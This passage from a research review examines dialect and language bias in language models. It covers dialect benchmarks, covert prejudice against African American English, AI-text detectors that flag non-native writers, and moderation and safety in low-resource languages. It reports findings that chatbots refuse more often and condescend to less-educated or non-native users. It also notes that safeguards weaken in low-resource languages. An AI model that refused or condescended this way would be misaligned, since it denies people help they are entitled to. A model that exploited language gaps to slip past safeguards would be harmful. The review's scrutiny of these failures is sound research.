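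Translating the questions did not reliably move the answers towards the opinions of people who speak the language. A model can therefore reply in perfect Turkish with views more common in the US. Asking it to answer as someone from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's opinions, but sometimes through stereotypes. Even a perfect match would not settle which opinions a model should express, since agreeing with the national majority would misrepresent the minority.

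### Dialects of English

Much of the research on English dialects relies on synthetic text. VALUE (2022) turns test questions in Standard American English into African American English (AAE) with rules for 11 grammatical features, which AAE speakers checked. Its successor, Multi-VALUE (2023), covers 50 varieties of English and 189 features. The features come from an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each one is in each variety. Given "She is always studying", the rule that drops forms of "to be" produces "She always studying", and the full set of AAE rules produces "She always be studying".

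DIALECTBENCH (2024) gathers existing datasets for 281 varieties of many languages, covering ten tasks such as translation and question answering. Its coverage is much wider than that of a benchmark that generates text by rule from one set of questions, but its material differs between varieties, so a performance gap between two of them is harder to interpret.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties and tested the small models Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three, on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google users. The first two columns of figures give the change in accuracy from SAE in percentage points, and the last gives the conditional loss from SAE to the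 dialect.

| Variety | BoolQ | MMLU | MMLU, conditional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean English | −3.1 | −2.8 | 11.2% |
| Indian English | −2.3 | −2.7 | 9.2% |
| African American English | −1.9 | −2.3 | 7.7% |
| Southern US English | −1.9 | −1.7 | 7.6% |
| Appalachian English | −2.0 | −2.8 | 6.2% |
| Chicano English | −0.5 | −6.1 | 4.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, counts only questions the model had previously answered correctly, so it can be misleading. When tested in Singaporean English, Gemma 2B got 21.6% of those MMLU questions wrong, but its overall score stayed at 34.1% because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Any rewording can change a weak model's guesses, so the smaller net changes are a better guide to the harm.

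The 6.1-point drop for Chicano English is also too large. Multi-VALUE's Chicano rules changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions, and the table compares accuracy on those with SAE accuracy on all 11,672. Only 4.8% of the answers that were correct in SAE became wrong in Chicano English, so the drop on the same questions can be at most 3.3 points.

Pan and colleagues also applied grammar rules one at a time. Dropping "the" rarely mattered, but moving a prepositional phrase to the start of the sentence lowered accuracy in all three models. The researchers looked more closely at three rules that several dialects share: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem with the car"), dropping "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, it accounted for at least 45% of the drop in accuracy caused by the whole dialect, and for 64% to 85%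 in the American dialects. Developers could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy on those questions by training models on a few constructions.

Newer and larger models still have trouble with dialects. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra as an email assistant. They used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based tool, to convert the requests into Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and Black South African English. When the model answered questions from an email archive, its accuracy fell by 2.6 to 3.9 percentage points from 92.8%. Most of the loss remained even when the search had found the right email.

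Results varied more when the assistant had to take actions. In one test, the 52.7% success rate fell by 14.7 points for Indian English and 8.7 points for Singaporean English, but did not change for Black South African English. In another, only Singaporean English had a clear effect, a loss of 7 points.

Chen and colleagues included a control that Pan's team lacked: plain rewrites of the same requests in standard English. With one exception, these made no clear difference, so rewording alone does not explain the dialect losses. Standard English requests that only hinted at what the user wanted lowered scores more than dialect did, by 22.4 points in the first action test. Requests with systematic grammatical errors like a learner's lowered scores by 9.3 points in that test and had no clear effect in the other two.

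Synthetic text probably understates the problem for AAE. For ReDial (2025), Lin and colleagues had AAE speakers rewrite about 1,200 reasoning prompts by hand. Models' scores fell considerably more on these prompts than on rule-converted versions of the same prompts. People change vocabulary and phrasing as well as grammar, so their versions are closer to real use, but it is harder to tell which change caused an error. A significant gap remained even when models were told to translate the prompt into SAE first.

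In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized English dialects. Typos widened the gap.

Despite these failures, some models can recognise AAE. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested whether models could find five grammatical features, including the "be" in "She be working late", in 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.91 with reasoning and 0.69 without, where 1 would mean finding every feature with no false alarms. When asked to continue the conversations, all the models used less AAE than the human speakers did. Gemini with reasoning, which was the best at recognising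 AAE, used the least.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar preference for Standard American English (SAE) in six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. After a passage in African American English (AAE), all six gave a higher probability to an SAE continuation than to the AAE original. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect. The preference was weaker when the models had to choose between two continuations. After AAE text, Phi-4 chose SAE 60% of the time, but Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time.

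The way the researchers made the pairs may explain part of the probability result. The AAE texts were real tweets with irregular spelling, while Gemini wrote the SAE versions. Language models tend to assign higher probability to tidy, machine-written text, whatever the dialect. Harvey and colleagues raise a related objection to an older set of paired tweets, where the people writing the SAE versions also removed swear words and made the tone more formal.

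A preference for SAE is most clearly harmful when a model edits or continues someone's own writing, because it replaces the writer's voice. In a chatbot's replies, more AAE is not necessarily better, and a model can understand a dialect fully without imitating it. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features their replies contained.

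### Speech

People who talk to a model depend on speech recognition as well, and a model that reads AAE perfectly will still fail if it receives the wrong words. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the software replaces with a wrong word, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the person said.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the US. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or about seven errors compared with four in a 20-word sentence. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the way the systems processed sound.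 Grammar can also contribute. Martin and Tang (2020) found that speech recognisers had trouble with the use of "be" for habitual actions in African American English.

Both studies tested software from 2020 or earlier, so their figures do not show the error rates of today's recognisers. Human transcribers are not a reliable standard for comparison, because a 2019 study by Jones and colleagues found that court reporters transcribed AAE far less accurately than their certification requires.

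## How models judge, filter and protect speakers differently

A model can treat people worse because of how they write, even when it interprets their words correctly. The writer may never find out, because someone else often uses the model, such as an employer ranking applicants, a university checking essays or a platform removing posts.

### Covert prejudice

Linguists have long measured attitudes to language varieties with the matched-guise test. Listeners hear the same message in two varieties and judge the speaker each time, so any difference between the judgements comes from the variety.

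Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models:

1. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE with translations into SAE. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. They put each version into an unfinished sentence about its writer, such as "a person who says this tends to be".
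3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
4. They compared the probabilities for the two versions and averaged over all pairs and several wordings of the sentence.

For n pairs, the score of a word x is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | AAE text i) / P(x | SAE text i)]

A positive score means the model links the word more strongly with AAE than with SAE. If "lazy" always had a probability of 0.4% after the AAE version and 0.2% after the SAE version, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. The prompts never mention race.

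Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, linked with African American English. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which American students described ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all had "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" among the five adjectives they linked most strongly with the dialect. The same three were among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, the models' associations were much more favourable, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive.

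The models also linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations they associated most with AAE, while psychologist, professor and economist were among those they associated most with SAE. The strength of a job's link with AAE accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE. A real court would not decide a case on a tweet alone, so these figures show the direction of the bias but not how often it would change a verdict.

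Training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape a model's behaviour, did not remove the bias against speakers of African American English (AAE). Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the top adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For AAE speakers it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that developers know about open racism and train against it, while the usual feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat dialects equally.

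GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak on its own. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test, measuring two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, before and after preference training. Three training methods barely changed Llama 3's covert associations, and the one method they tried on Mistral did no better. Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE, so the stereotype is not purely negative in every model.

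In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge two people when comparing them directly, as they might when ranking job applicants. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The SAE versions got better ratings on nearly every trait even when the models rated one tweet at a time. Showing the models both versions together generally widened the gap. In DeepSeek-V3, the gap grew by about half on average, measured against how much the differences varied from pair to pair. The effect was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

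Naming the dialect in a label often widened the side-by-side gap further. This need not contradict the favourable associations that Hofmann and colleagues found when they named African Americans, because the two tests measure different things. Safety training may teach a model not to insult a racial group without teaching it that AAE is as articulate as SAE.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training Llama to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for several others. Results were also mixed when it compared tweets side by side.

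In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to housing and to two Nigerian varieties. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured the probability of words that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Averaged over the three settings, the score for negative words was +0.123 for Pidgin and +0.154 for AAE, and the two did not differ significantly. These figures do not support the claim in the paper's summary that Pidgin was penalised most.

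Both negative and positive words became more likely after Pidgin sentences, while positive words became less likely after AAE sentences. The table subtracts the average score for positive words from the average for negative words, so a figure above zero means worse treatment than SAE.

| Setting | AAE | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
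| Neighbour | 0.31 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Roommate | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.20 |

By this measure, AAE fares worst in all three settings and Nigerian Standard English fares better than SAE. Abdullah and Orji describe Nigerian Standard English as penalised in the neighbour and roommate settings, but they base this on an average over all words, which is low mainly because negative words became less likely.

Pidgin has a stereotype of its own. The words whose probability rose most were "foreign" for a neighbour and "corrupt" and "lazy" for a tenant. But the effects are small, because dialect moved the scores only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as trivial statements such as liking red or liking blue. Another limitation is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

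These four studies all use the same collection of tweet pairs, so they support one another less than they seem to. Harvey and colleagues objected that in paired tweets the SAE version may also be more formal. If that is true here, some of the gap in traits such as politeness comes from tone. Hofmann and colleagues partly addressed this by testing noisy text and unpaired tweets, and still found the bias.

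Word probabilities and trait ratings also don't directly measure a model's decisions. Abdullah and Orji cite a survey that found bias in probabilities correlates only weakly with bias in applications, and Kondapally and colleagues caution that their ratings do not translate directly into outcomes. A more convincing test would give models complete job or rental applications, written in different dialects but with the same qualifications, and count who gets an interview or a viewing.

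### Non-native writers

Schools and journals use detectors that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A false positive, in which the detector labels a person's text as AI-written, can lead to an accusation of cheating.

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors of AI-generated text on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-generated. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

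Liang and colleagues trace this to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to write predictable text, so some detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which also makes their text predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the words in the American essays, the flagging rate rose to 56.7%, though not all of those flags were clearly wrong because ChatGPT had edited the essays.

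The two groups of writers also differed in age, task and subject. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the test in Czech, comparing essays by learners with essays by native schoolchildren. It found no consistent bias against learners in any of three detectors. The best detector, a commercial product called Plagramme, wrongly flagged 2 of 100 essays by learners and 1 of 100 by native schoolchildren.

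The learners' Czech was less predictable than the native children's. Al Ali and colleagues explain that grammar mistakes raise perplexity while a small vocabulary lowers it, and that mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because it has so many word endings. The bias in English therefore doesn't necessarily appear in other languages.

In English, the gap between non-native and native writers had shrunk but not disappeared. The detector Plagramme wrongly flagged 23.1% of Liang's TOEFL essays as AI-written and none of the American ones. Its scores barely correlated with perplexity on these essays, so something else about them must have caused the errors.

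Some tests of AI-text detectors in English have found no bias. Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on essays for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, and reached nearly 100% accuracy with no sign of bias against non-native writers. They tested the detectors on the same kind of essay, which is easier than judging unfamiliar text. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported no significant bias in its own product for texts of at least 300 words, but a vendor's test is weaker evidence than an independent one.

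*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested three popular tools on 72 journal abstracts and reported that their errors fell disproportionately on non-native authors. The sample was small, and Pratama inferred who was a native speaker from the country of each author's institution.

The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's background. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after native speakers had edited them. The manuscripts came from a collection of 135,389 such pairs. For those written before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by humans, the false positive rate ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another.

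Editing manuscripts by non-native writers lowered the MAGE detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. If detectors simply penalised non-native style, editing should have lowered the rate for all of them. The study has no manuscripts by native writers, so it cannot show whether native or non-native writers face more false positives. One of its authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

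A detector's low error rate on one kind of text also may not hold for another. Binoculars, the detector with the 0% rate, was only 68% accurate in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), which used essays by German and Spanish learners of English. The paper's own detector was 82% accurate. A university would therefore need to know a detector's false positive rate on its own students' writing before it could treat a flag as evidence.

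Chatbots can also give worse answers to people who describe themselves as less educated or less fluent. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises a study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the US. They also refused more often and were more likely to use condescending language with these users.

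The questions were the same for every user, so the biographies caused the difference. But few people introduce themselves this way, and the three models are now old. A chatbot that stores facts about its users could still have similar information, even if they don't include it in their questions.

Haq and Saldías tested whether stating an identity has the same effect as writing in a dialect. They asked two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when told the user was Black, but not when the instruction had features of African American English. Answers to the dialect prompts were more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion. Each identity and dialect was tested with only one wording, which may account for some of the difference.

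### Moderation

Social media platforms use language models to find posts that break their rules. These filters can fail speakers of a language by removing their harmless posts or by leaving up threats against them. Halevy and colleagues (2021) found that toxicity detectors rated African American English as more toxic than equivalent text in standard English, and common methods of removing bias did not solve the problem.

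Platforms cannot easily build a filter for every language, so they use multilingual models that learn mostly from English and apply what they learn to other languages. *Lost in Translation* (2023), a report by Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, argues that these models miss local context and often rely on machine-translated text containing errors or words that native speakers would not use. When a model fails in one language, developers also have trouble noticing the failure and finding its cause.

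CDT later studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. A platform may list Arabic as a supported language, but moderators who know Egyptian or Gulf Arabic, or models trained on it, can misread a Maghrebi Arabic post from Morocco.

Models have improved since 2023, which weakens CDT's argument about basic comprehension. Burkert and colleagues found that translation scores for the lowest-resource languages have risen a lot. A modern chatbot can also apply a written policy to a post without thousands of labelled examples in that language. These improvements weaken CDT's argument about context less, since a model can translate a sentence correctly and still not recognise a local slur or a joke. Platforms also have to check enormous numbers of posts cheaply, which favours small models, and those have the largest performance gaps between languages.

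### Safeguards

Safety training mostly uses English examples. Refusals carry over to other languages to some extent because models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku use many of the same internal concepts in different languages. If a French request activates the same internal concept of a weapon as an English one, the model can refuse it without having seen a French example.

This works less well when the model knows a language poorly. It may not recognise what the request means, or may recognise it too weakly to refuse. English examples also leave out insults, scams and political threats that exist only in other places. *The Language Barrier* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that adding safety examples in low-resource languages helped little, and concluded that the main weakness comes from the earlier stage of training, when the model learns the language itself.

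In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4's safeguards were much less reliable in low-resource languages than in English. Singapore's AI Safety Institute later led a joint test of two open models with partners from countries including Japan, Kenya and the UK. The test used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, among them English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

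The automatic graders also varied in reliability when the testers compared them with human reviewers. A model that misreads Telugu may fail to refuse a harmful request, and a grader with the same weakness may then mark the answer as safe. Speakers of each language therefore need to check its refusal rates, especially where a low-resource language appears as safe as English.
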